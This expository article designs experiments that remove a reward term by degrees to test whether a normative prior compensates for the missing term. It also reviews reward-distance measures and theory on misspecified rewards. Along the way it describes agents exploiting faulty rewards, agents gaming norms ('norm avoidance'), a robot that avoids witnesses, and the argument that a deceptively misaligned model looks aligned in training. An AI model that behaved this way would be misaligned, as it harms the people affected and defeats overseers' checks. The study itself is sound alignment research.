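# Removing reward terms by degrees to test whether a normative prior makes up for them

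## Reward terms, missing terms and normative priors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A human designer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward, and can leave something out. For example, the designer of a robot that carries parcels along city pavements might reward each delivery and subtract a little for every second the trip takes, but forget to subtract anything for knocking people over. On a busy street, the fastest route may run straight through a group of pedestrians, and the reward includes no penalty for hitting them.

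Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the same fault in a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage in advance. The paper argued that the designer had wanted something closer to the task subject to common-sense constraints. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) gives the example of a robot that runs over a human to reach its target sooner, and more colloquially describes an implicit "without doing anything bad" at the end of every objective.

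A normative prior is meant to supply that clause through learning. It is a model or starting policy that developers acquire separately from the task reward, and it favours behaviour that conforms to social norms. Would it keep the delivery robot away from pedestrians when the reward does not?

### Policies, rewards and their terms

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole trip. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Because training compares policies only by these numbers, an outcome that the reward function leaves out cannot make one policy look worse than another.

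Designers commonly build the reward as a weighted sum. Each reward term measures one kind of outcome, and its weight sets how much that outcome counts. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a trajectory ξ (one complete run of states and actions) earns

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ),

where each φ is a measured feature of the run, such as seconds elapsed or people struck, and each w is its weight.

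Robots that move among people provide many real examples of reward terms. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists rewards for arrival and penalties for collisions, for coming uncomfortably close to a person and for exceeding a time limit. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) combines a base component with one for progress and one for rotation. The base component gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a human and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also subtracts a small amount when the robot enters a person's comfort zone, and more as the robot gets closer. Designers choose these values, and the choice affects the robot's behavior. In tests of the walking robot in *EmoBipedNav* (2025), larger penalties for entering people's discomfort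 zones (−0.6, for instance, against a standard −0.1) led the robot to enter them less often and take longer to arrive.

The intended reward expresses everything the designer wants, including the parts the designer forgot to write. The training reward is the one the agent learns from. Many papers call them the true reward and the proxy reward. An invented calculation for the delivery robot shows how much they can differ. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, each second subtracts 0.1, and each person knocked over should subtract 20. The crowded pavement takes 60 seconds and carries a one-in-two chance of knocking one person over. The way round takes 80 seconds and endangers nobody.

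| | Crowded pavement | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 |
| Time | −6 | −8 |
| **Training reward** | **4** | **2** |
| Expected cost of people knocked over | −10 | 0 |
| **Intended reward** | **−6** | **2** |

The route through the crowd scores 2 points more than the route around it under the training reward, but 8 points less under the intended reward. A robot that learns perfectly from the training reward will therefore go through the crowd, and better learning makes this more certain.

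Published reward functions have had faults of this kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. The other two ranked the drives correctly, but none of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

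That last finding concerns the size of weights as much as missing terms, since omission in practice is often a matter of degree. A collision penalty that is far too light does the same sort of damage as one that is absent. A designer may still keep it light, because an agent that drives badly may learn to stay parked if every early crash brings a very large penalty. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can avoid this with a good enough starting policy, or with a penalty that begins small and grows to its proper size as the driving improves. Researchers behind eight publications described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all had used trial and error, changing weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

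### Where a normative prior can sit

A normative prior can act on the agent's choice of actions, making some of the available actions more likely and others less likely at each step. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a text classifier to classify a description of each available action, then re-ranked the agent's options based on the result. On the delivery robot, such a classifier would mark down "push between the two pedestrians" but not "wait at the kerb", while the reward for speed stayed exactly as the designer wrote it. Such a filter has weaknesses. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains agents under a supervising module that reasons about explicit norms, and warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the norms much as other agents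 game their rewards.

A prior can also sit in the agent's beliefs about what the designer wants. The agent then treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and the prior fixes how plausible each candidate was before that evidence came in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an agent of this type. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down, w* for the weights the designer really wants, and M̃ for the environment the designer had in mind. Bayes' rule gives

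P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*).

The first factor on the right is high when the written reward leads to behaviour that the intended reward would score well *in the environment the designer had in mind*. In the test world, the designer considered dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. The training map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the agent can't infer from a written reward that ignores lava whether the designer minds it. The agent therefore considers many candidate rewards, plans for the worst of them, and avoids lava when it encounters it.

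The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot if its designer pictured only empty pavements. But if the designer had watched the robot on crowded streets and still written no penalty, the omission would count in the first factor as evidence that collisions do not matter much, and the prior would have to outweigh it. The lava experiment contains no social norms; the caution comes from planning for the worst case. A normative version would give more weight in the second factor, P(w*), to rewards that penalise hurting people. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested a cruder prior of this kind, under which a random change to the environment is more likely to be bad than good.

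The third place is in the weights of a pretrained model. These are the parameters set by training on general text before any task reward arrives, not the weights on reward terms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models given extra pretraining text in which AI systems behave well were still better aligned after the usual later stages of training than models that had received the later stages alone. If a language model of this kind steered the delivery robot, whatever it had absorbed about behaviour on pavements would be part of the policy from the first day. This prior therefore takes little work to obtain, but it seems easier to lose than one held in a separate classifier, because training on the task reward changes the parameters that hold it, while the classifier changes only if somebody retrains it.

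### Correction or coincidence

An experiment can test whether an agent with a normative prior stays near the intended behaviour as the designer removes more of a reward term. The omission size α measures how much of the term the designer has removed, from 0 for an intact term to 1 for an absent one.

A simpler test would be to delete the penalty altogether and train a robot that has the prior, but if the robot then goes round the crowd and hurts nobody, an observer can't tell whether the prior is responsible. The pavement may have been so full that pushing through took 90 seconds instead of 60. The crowded route would then earn 1 point in training against 2 for the way round, and a robot without the prior would have gone round as well.

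The two explanations can be called value correction and coincidental alignment. In value correction, the behaviour changes because the prior supplies the missing value. This can happen in Superhero World, one of the text-based games that Al Nahian and colleagues built. The violent way to stop a bank robbery is shorter than the peaceful one, so an agent trained on the task reward alone drifts towards violence, and a prior that turns it to the longer route has made a difference. In coincidental alignment, behaviour matches the intention for some other reason, often because the task reward already favours it. Avoiding bad conduct in their Playground World is an example. A child can get ready for a match without interrupting or mocking a teammate, and those acts earn nothing, so an agent trained on the task reward alone should learn to avoid them.

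The other reward terms can also produce the desired behavior by coincidence. If someone deleted the penalty for hitting a human from the reward that Van Der Meer and colleagues used, the penalty for entering a person's comfort zone would remain, and it might keep the robot at a distance without any help from a prior. Knox and colleagues point to a similar overlap between a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs, since both penalize damage to the car. A penalty for repair costs would likewise give a delivery robot some reason to avoid hitting people.

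An agent that is wary of everything unfamiliar is harder to classify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. A robot that avoided pedestrians only because it avoided everything unfamiliar would not harm them, but it would not have supplied the missing value, and by the definition above its good conduct is a coincidence. The distinction starts to matter once pedestrians become familiar to the robot, or once the safe option is the unfamiliar one.

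The problem is harder with language models, because the reason for their good behaviour may be completely hidden. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model which takes its role as an AI assistant to mean being genuinely aligned, and one which takes it to mean being deceptively misaligned, would behave identically in the training context, so alignment training could not correct the mistake. The paper offers no experimental support for this argument, but the logic carries over, in that intended behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about its cause.

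It helps a good deal to test a second robot on the same street, trained on the same reduced reward but without the prior. If it also goes round the crowd, the term wasn't needed for the task. If it goes into the crowd while the first robot goes round, the prior changed something, at least on that street with the penalty removed entirely. But this compares the robots only at the most extreme setting. The first robot might go into the crowd too, and the experimenter might then dismiss the prior even though it would have coped with a penalty at a tenth of its proper size. Removing less of the penalty can cause the opposite mistake. If the penalty in the table is halved from 20 points to 10, the crowded pavement earns −1 and the way round earns 2, so a robot with no prior still behaves well. An experimenter who tested only the robot with the prior at that setting would credit the prior with a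 result produced by the remaining half of the penalty. Both robots therefore need to be tested at each step of the removal.

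## How to remove a reward term by degrees and measure the effect

Testing the robot with the prior and the robot without it at every omission size α uses a factorial design. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E4, recommends this design for trials of drug pairs, including pairs in which one drug should reduce the other's side effects. Each group of patients takes a fixed dose of each drug, and the researchers fit a single surface to all the results. In a reward experiment, the omission corresponds to the drug with the side effects, and the normative prior corresponds to the drug that should reduce them. The European regulator EMA still lists the guideline as the current effective version on its page *ICH E4 Dose response information to support drug registration*.

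### The procedure

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a normative prior keeps the delivery robot from knocking people over. The experiment has five steps.

1. Choose the reward term to remove, here the penalty of 20 points for each person knocked over. Write down the intended reward with that term intact. It stays the same throughout and serves only to score behaviour.
2. Fix five or more omission sizes, including 0 and 1. A reasonable set is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Each size gives one training reward.
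3. Train one group of agents with the prior and one without it on each training reward. Keep the streets, the learning algorithm and the amount of training the same for both groups.
4. Repeat every training run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the network, and runs that differ only in their seed can end in different policies.
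5. Stop the learning, let every agent make many deliveries, and score them all on the intended reward. An agent's average score estimates J, its expected intended reward.

Testing six omission sizes in two groups, with ten seeds per combination, requires training 120 agents. The sample size for the statistics is the number of agents, because you can learn very little from even a thousand deliveries by one robot about how the next training run would turn out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used the same basic protocol without a prior, training agents on a faulty reward and evaluating them on the true one.

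Five omission sizes are more than the minimum for a medical dose trial. FDA asks for at least two doses besides the placebo and prefers more, because comparing a single dose with a placebo can show a difference but not the shape of the response. An experimenter who also wants to find the point at which behaviour changes needs several sizes on each side of it. The range matters too, because according to FDA, researchers often discover at the end of a trial that all their doses were too high to differ in effect, or that none was high enough. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can run a small pilot that trains a few agents without the prior at widely spaced omission sizes, find where their behaviour starts to change, and put more of the main experiment's sizes there.

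Each omission size needs freshly trained agents. Training one robot with the full penalty and then lowering the penalty in stages would take less training overall, but worse behavior at the end might come from either the lower penalty or the longer training. Good behavior might persist only because of what the robot learned in the early stages. Drug trials that raise every patient's dose in steps have the same problem, and the FDA notes that such a trial cannot by itself separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time on the drug.

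Comparing robots that other designers have already built is no substitute either. Knox and colleagues found that designers often tune their rewards by trial and error. The heaviest penalties may therefore belong to the agents that were hardest to train. The FDA describes a similar problem in medicine. If doctors raise the dose until a patient responds, only poor responders reach the highest dose, so a crude analysis makes it look less effective than a moderate one.

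When the prior is a separate classifier, the experimenter can create the group without the prior by switching the classifier off. This is harder when the prior is part of a pretrained model, because a robot steered by such a model differs from an untrained robot in general competence as well as in its norms. The proper comparison is a robot steered by a model of the same size and skill whose pretraining lacked the normative material.

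A low score on the intended reward can also come from a failure to optimise the training reward, not from the omitted term. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that scoring a trained policy can't separate a bad reward from a failure to optimise it. To check for this failure, the experimenter scores every agent that lacks the prior on all six training rewards. The agents trained on a given reward should score highest on it. If agents trained on another reward score higher, the training of the lower-scoring agents was incomplete.

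The amount of training also needs checking, because a prior that makes up for a weakened reward term after a short run may stop doing so after a longer one. The FDA similarly wants each drug dose to be given long enough for its full effect to appear. Repeating part of the experiment under stronger optimisation pressure, meaning a stronger push towards higher training reward, shows whether the prior only delays the harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied this pressure by changing how much randomness the training method encouraged in the policy.

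### Five ways to grade an omission

An experimenter can remove half of a reward term in several ways, and they don't all produce the same problem for the agent.

| Way of removing the term | What α measures | The delivery robot at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the weight by 1 − α | Share of the weight removed | Knocking a person over costs 10 points instead of 20 |
| Drop k of L terms | k/L | Two of four safety penalties are gone |
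| Switch the term off in some episodes or states | Fraction of episodes or states without the term | The penalty applies on half of the streets |
| Add noise | Size of the random error relative to the term | The penalty is 20 points plus a random error of typically 10 |
| Substitute a poorer measure | Share of the term that comes from the poorer measure | Half of the penalty depends on people struck and half on complaints received |

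Scaling the weight changes one number and nothing else, which makes it the best choice for the main experiment. Write T for the chosen term and B for the rest of the intended reward. The training reward is then

R_α = B + (1 − α)T.

Karwowski and colleagues mixed a true reward R₀ with another reward R₁ in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. Each run used ten mixtures of the form R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁. Scaling down the weight on one term is a special case. If R₀ is B + T, where T is that term and B is the rest of the reward, and R₁ is B alone, then R_t = B + (1 − t)T. In their experiments, however, R₁ was random, so a larger t distorted the whole reward and not just one term.

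Dropping whole terms resembles what a forgetful designer does, but α then doesn't specify which terms are missing. For example, there are six ways to drop two of four penalties. Dropping the penalties for hitting people and for entering their comfort zone could do great harm, while dropping only one of these and a penalty for scratched paint could do none, because the remaining penalty would still keep the robot away from people. The experimenter should therefore test every combination, or a random selection, and report the spread as well as the average.

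The effect of switching the term off depends on whether the agent can tell when it is off. Suppose the penalty applies to a random half of all deliveries, with nothing to mark them. Any policy then earns B plus half of T on average, the same as if the designer had halved the weight, though the robot learns from a noisier signal. If the penalty instead applies on half of the streets, and the robot knows which street it is on, it can be careful where collisions are penalized and push through crowds elsewhere. It could even reroute onto the streets without the penalty. Pan and colleagues call this a fault of scope, and their example is a city that monitors traffic only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Removing the penalty by street comes closest to a designer forgetting a whole situation, as with the lava in the experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

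Unlike removing a reward term, adding random errors that average zero leaves each policy's expected reward unchanged, so an agent with unlimited experience would learn the same thing as it would without the noise. With limited experience, the agent may favour actions whose errors happened to be positive. Singha (2026) added noise of 10% to 30% to simulated human ratings in a single-author preprint, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The preprint reports that the comparison methods got worse almost in proportion to the noise, while a method that gives less weight to uncertain rewards kept safety violations near zero. That method contains no social norms, so a normative prior that helps against noise might also be stabilising learning without supplying any missing value. Noise experiments are therefore useful for comparison, but they can't replace experiments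 that remove a reward term.

Replacing a reward term with a poorer measure can add a harmful incentive as well as remove a useful one, because an agent can raise the measure while making the real outcome worse. For instance, a delivery robot that loses points for complaints has a reason to avoid witnesses as well as collisions. One of the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues built replaced commute time with average vehicle speed. They call this kind of fault ontological because the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. The mixing share is also only the nominal size of the change. For example, when an automatic checker supplies the reward for a language model, the error rate that the experimenter sets can differ from the rate that occurs during training.

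### Measuring how large an omission is

Equal reductions in a term's weight need not produce equal changes in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues explain why geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. As the designer lowers a weight, the direction turns gradually, but the best corner stays the same until the direction reaches a critical angle, when a different corner becomes the best. For the delivery robot, removing the first tenth of the penalty might change nothing, while removing a later tenth might send it into the crowd.

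The angle between two reward directions is therefore a more informative scale than the weight. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues discard any part of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The angle is then zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The numerical difference between the rewards is not a reliable measure of how differently they rank policies. Doubling every weight makes the difference large without changing the ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds that two rewards can be numerically very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, if both are small and one is the negative of the other.

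Gleave and colleagues devised a related measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no training. It has two stages. The first removes potential shaping, a kind of extra reward that gives the agent points for moving to a more promising state and takes them back when it leaves, and so doesn't change which policy is best. The second computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions (moves from one state to another through some action). The distance is

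D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Because a correlation is the cosine of an angle θ, this equals sin(θ/2), so EPIC is also a way to measure an angle, although its adjustment differs from the one that Karwowski and colleagues use.

To see how far these scales can differ from the weight, suppose that, after adjustment, the collision term varies three times as much as the rest of the reward and is uncorrelated with it. The angle at omission size α is then arctan(3) − arctan(3(1 − α)).

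| Omission size α | Angle | Distance sin(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.5° | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 15.3° | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 34.7° | 0.30 |
| 1 | 71.6° | 0.58 |

The last quarter of the weight accounts for more than half of the total angle. Evenly spaced weights would put almost no points in that range, so the sizes suggested earlier include 0.9.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a distance of this kind gives an upper bound on regret, which is the intended reward that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The bound holds if the chosen transitions include those that the policies make, and it shrinks to zero as the distance does. However, a large distance doesn't guarantee any loss. They give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy then earns the same, so even a completely wrong reward does no harm.

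Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for failing to bound regret when regret is measured as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. Their STARC measures take account of how the environment responds to actions, and bound the worst-case regret from above and below. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, regret had a correlation of 0.856 with one STARC measure, 0.778 with EPIC, and 0.782 with a measure from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). That paper objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on. The objection matters less for a hand-written penalty, because the penalty's formula applies to any transition.

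These correlations are high, but small technical choices can greatly reduce them. Changing how EPIC's adjusted rewards were normalised and how the distance between them was measured cut its correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052. Distances estimated from samples can also be much too large. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was zero, although the estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order. Reward distances are therefore most useful before training, for choosing how much of a term to remove and for comparing removal by scaling with removal by another method.

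After training, the experimenter can use a more direct scale, the intended reward that the agents without the prior lose at each omission size. On a graph with this loss on the horizontal axis and the loss of the agents with the prior on the vertical axis, the points lie along the diagonal if the prior does nothing and along the horizontal axis if it prevents all the harm. This scale measures actual damage to behaviour, but it applies only to the environment and amount of training that produced it, and the choice of seeds affects its accuracy.

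### The share of loss prevented

The same graph suggests a way to express the benefit of the prior as a single number at each omission size. Write J_none(α) for the average intended reward of agents without the prior at omission size α, and J_prior(α) for that of agents with it. The share of loss prevented is

C(α) = 1 − [J_prior(0) − J_prior(α)] / [J_none(0) − J_none(α)].

This reference introduces the formula, which is not an established measure. Each bracket is the intended reward that one group loses as α rises from 0. If agents without the prior fall from 2 points to −6 and agents with it fall from 1.5 to −0.5, the losses are 8 and 2. C is then 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, which means the prior prevented three quarters of the loss. A C of 0 means the prior prevented none of the loss, and a negative C means the omission did more harm with the prior than without it.

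C is undefined at α = 0, where both brackets are zero, and at any larger α where the agents without the prior lose nothing, as on the very full pavement described earlier, where even a robot without the prior goes round. If their loss is still zero at α = 1, the term is redundant in that environment, and good conduct by the robot with the prior is coincidental alignment. If their loss is zero only at small α, the experimenter has not removed enough of the term to change behaviour.

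A loss close to zero is almost as troublesome. If agents without the prior lose 0.1 points and the uncertainty is 0.3, C can be almost any number, positive or negative. The experimenter should report C only where the loss without the prior is clearly above zero, and always report the two losses next to it.

C also doesn't measure how much the prior lowers the score when the reward is intact. A robot that never leaves the depot scores 0 on the intended reward at every omission size. Its score doesn't fall as the penalty is removed, so its C is 1 even though it delivers no parcels. J_none(0) − J_prior(0) measures the loss under the intact reward. The loss is 2 points for the parked robot, which is the full value of the delivery by the way round, and 0.5 points for the prior in the example above.

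### Control arms

Any strong prior makes it harder for training to change the policy, whether or not the prior contains norms. One common form is a KL penalty, which reduces the agent's reward as its action probabilities move away from those of the policy it started from, its base policy. An agent under this penalty may exploit a missing term less because it learns everything less thoroughly. A control group with a meaningless prior of equal strength separates this effect from the effect of norms. If the prior is a classifier, the experimenter can shuffle its scores, so that "push between the two pedestrians" might receive the score that belongs to "wait at the kerb". For a pretrained model, the equivalent is extra training on the same amount of text about an irrelevant subject.

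The experimenter should match the strength of the normative and shuffled priors by their effect during training, because the same KL penalty can change one agent's behavior a lot and another's very little. This means matching how far the final policies are from their base policies, or how often the prior changes the chosen action. If the shuffled prior then prevents as much of the loss as the normative one, the norms contributed nothing.

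A finding that the prior does not compensate also needs a control. Drug trials often include a medicine already known to work. If that medicine shows no benefit either, the FDA treats the trial as unable to detect one, and the new drug may still work. In the reward experiment, the control can be a hand-written filter that blocks any move likely to hit a person. If the filter prevents most of the loss and the normative prior prevents none, the prior has failed. If neither helps, the problem is probably in how the experiment connects priors to actions.

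The over-weighted arm extends the scale below zero, to α = −0.5, where the penalty for knocking a person over is 30 points. No training reward can make a perfect learner do better than the intended reward does, so if agents without the prior do better at α = −0.5 than at α = 0, their training was imperfect and the intact penalty was too weak for them. The prior might then improve behaviour even at α = 0, just as a heavier penalty would. The arm also helps to express the prior as an amount of penalty. If agents with the prior at α = 0.6 behave like agents without it at α = 0.2, the prior is worth about 40% of the original weight there. Agents with the prior at α = 0 may behave like agents without it at a negative α, and the experimenter needs this arm to find that match. Adding the prior to a full penalty could also leave the robot parked, as a very large penalty can.

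Another arm reduces a reward term that encourages behaviour social norms discourage. For example, a robot that helps train guide dogs might earn points for stepping into the path of a dog and its handler. Blocking people's way is normally rude. It also takes the robot time, so a robot without the prior will stop doing it once the bonus is small enough. A normative prior should make it stop sooner, or at least give it no reason to continue. The prior should therefore prevent none of the loss here, and C may be negative. If C is clearly positive, the prior is preserving the intended behaviour through something other than social norms. For instance, the base policy might have contained examples of the task.

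### Analysing the curves

The main statistical question is whether the effect of the omission depends on the prior, which statisticians call an interaction. In its simplest form, the analysis fits

J = b₀ + b₁α + b₂P + b₃αP,

where P is 1 for agents with the prior and 0 for the others. The coefficient b₁ is the slope for agents without the prior, and is negative if the omission does harm. The coefficient b₂ is the difference that the prior makes when the reward is intact, and b₃ is the difference that it makes to the slope. In the example with losses of 8 and 2 points, straight lines would give b₁ = −8, b₂ = −0.5 and b₃ = 6. The share of loss prevented is then −b₃/b₁, again 0.75, and is the same at every omission size.

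The curves may bend or drop, so the experimenter should also fit a model with a separate average at each omission size and test all the interaction terms together. Testing omission sizes one pair at a time wastes information. FDA advises researchers to focus on the whole dose-response function, since a trend across all doses can be clear even when no two doses differ reliably. For the same reason, the groups in a factorial trial can be fairly small, although FDA suggests enlarging the placebo group and the group on the lowest combination of doses when the low end of the range matters. The reward experiment needs extra seeds at α = 0, because the calculation of C at every other omission size uses J_none(0) and J_prior(0).

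To estimate the uncertainty in C, the experimenter can draw agents at random from each group, with repeats allowed, recalculate C, and do this thousands of times. The spread of these values of C gives an interval. If the results come from several environments, rescaling J helps make them comparable. Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst possible policy earns 0 and the best earns 1.

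If the curve for agents with the prior looks flat, the experimenter still needs an equivalence test. Failing to find a slope is weak evidence that there is none, since an experiment with three noisy agents per group would rarely find one. An equivalence test assumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses the smallest loss that would matter, say 0.4 points. The curve counts as flat only if the 90% confidence interval for J_prior(0) − J_prior(α) lies entirely between −0.4 and 0.4 at every omission size. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 0.4 or more and the other against a gain of 0.4 or more. Even then, the flat curve is evidence for the prior only if the agents without it lost a good deal over the same range.

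A breakpoint is an omission size at which the curve suddenly steepens or drops. To look for one, the experimenter fits a line that may change slope at some point c, and another that may jump there, and tries many values of c. Because the search picks the value that fits best, an ordinary significance test will find breaks too easily. It is safer to simulate many data sets from a smooth curve, run the same search on each, and check how often it finds a break as large as the one in the real data. If behaviour changes between α = 0.75 and α = 0.9, the experimenter has to train more agents at sizes between them to locate the break more precisely.

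Averages can completely hide an abrupt change in behavior. FDA notes that a trial giving each patient one fixed dose shows the average response of each group, but not the shape of any individual's response. Suppose every robot switches abruptly from going round the crowd to going through it, but at α = 0.6 with one seed and at 0.9 with another. The average score then falls gradually, although no robot ever behaves in an intermediate way. Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes of this sort as they enlarged their models, so this could happen in practice. Plotting each agent's score separately reveals the abrupt change, because the scores at the middle omission sizes form two clusters with few agents near the average.

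## What theory predicts as the omission grows

Researchers have worked out mathematically how much worse an agent can do when its reward is incomplete, so an experimenter can predict parts of these curves before training any agents. Most of this work leaves out normative priors. Adding one takes a short derivation, and the prediction depends heavily on whether the prior acts on the agent's behaviour or on its beliefs about the designer.

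### Rewards that ignore an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. A human's utility, which corresponds to the intended reward, rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The human gives a robot a training reward that rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

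Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on an attribute that the training reward counts, and score higher, so the world would not have settled yet.

This final state isn't necessarily bad for the human, because the lowest level of the ignored attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad. First, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, an ignored attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, any training reward that ignores an attribute eventually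 brings utility down to u or below, however low u is and whichever optimisation algorithm is used. If the first condition fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and a shared resource limits the sum of their squares to 100. The training reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this reward, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They found that rewarding any other pair of attributes also eventually led to a loss of utility.

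The same formulas can be used to explain the early rise in utility. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 6.5 each, which leaves about 2.8 each for revenue and engagement quality. Utility is then 18.6. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, where revenue and engagement quality are 7.1 each and the other two are zero. An experimenter who stopped training near the peak would conclude that the omission was harmless or even useful.

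The same formulas predict how the loss grows with the omission. If the experimenter drops whole terms, the final utility is 20 with all four attributes in the training reward, 17.3 with three, 14.1 with two and 10 with one. If the experimenter instead scales down only the weight on well-being, the results are as follows.

| Omission size α | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
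| 0.5 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 17.3 |

Removing the first half of the weight causes less than a quarter of the total loss. The curve has no breakpoint, because the possible states form a smooth surface and the best state moves smoothly along it as the weight falls. But in the small environments that Karwowski and colleagues studied, the best policy jumps from one corner to another. Whether an experiment finds a gradual decline or a sudden drop may therefore depend more on the environment than on the agent.

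The loss in the recommender example is also limited. Because the formula squares each attribute, pushing well-being below zero would use up the resource again, so the system stops at zero. Utility can fall without limit only if lowering an attribute keeps freeing resources for the others, and in many experiments it won't. For example, a delivery robot saves time by pushing past people in its way, but once it is taking the fastest route, pushing anyone else saves no more time.

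The theorems also assume that every attribute competes with the others. Safety and speed did not compete on the very crowded pavement described earlier. An experimenter measuring a prior therefore has to choose a task in which the omitted term competes with the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. In one, the human regularly updates the training reward. In the other, the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its starting level, so any gain in a suitably chosen training reward is an equal gain in utility. They warn that this is hard when the set of ignored attributes is large and unknown. A normative prior can be seen as a partial version of the second remedy, since it protects only the attributes that social norms cover.

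### Rewards that keep every term but weigh it wrongly

Those theorems apply only at α = 1, where the term is gone. For smaller omissions, the training reward still contains every term but gives one too little weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call such rewards tradeoff proxies and analyse them in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

The result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which raising any attribute lowers another. An agent that fully optimises a tradeoff proxy always ends up on this frontier, but possibly at a point the human dislikes. If the possible states are bounded, then for any point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads the agent to an outcome no better for the human than that point. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some weights, it buys the cheapest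 ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

The guarantee about the frontier suggests that removing a reward term completely differs from leaving a trace of it. Suppose two routes take the delivery robot equally long, but one passes through a group of pedestrians. With 1% of the penalty left, a robot that optimises perfectly still takes the empty route, because even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. With no penalty (α = 1), it has no reason to prefer either route. Real training is noisy, so a robot may not learn such a small difference, but an experimenter should still expect some harm at α = 1 that a very light penalty would have prevented.

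Cross and colleagues also prove a more pessimistic result for errors of any form. In a world with continuously varying states, an agent's values can match human values to within any tolerance, however small, in all but an arbitrarily small fraction of cases, and still lead to the worst possible outcome under enough optimisation. They prove this by adding a narrow spike of high value at the state that humans like least. In a simpler example, two railway switches have four possible settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

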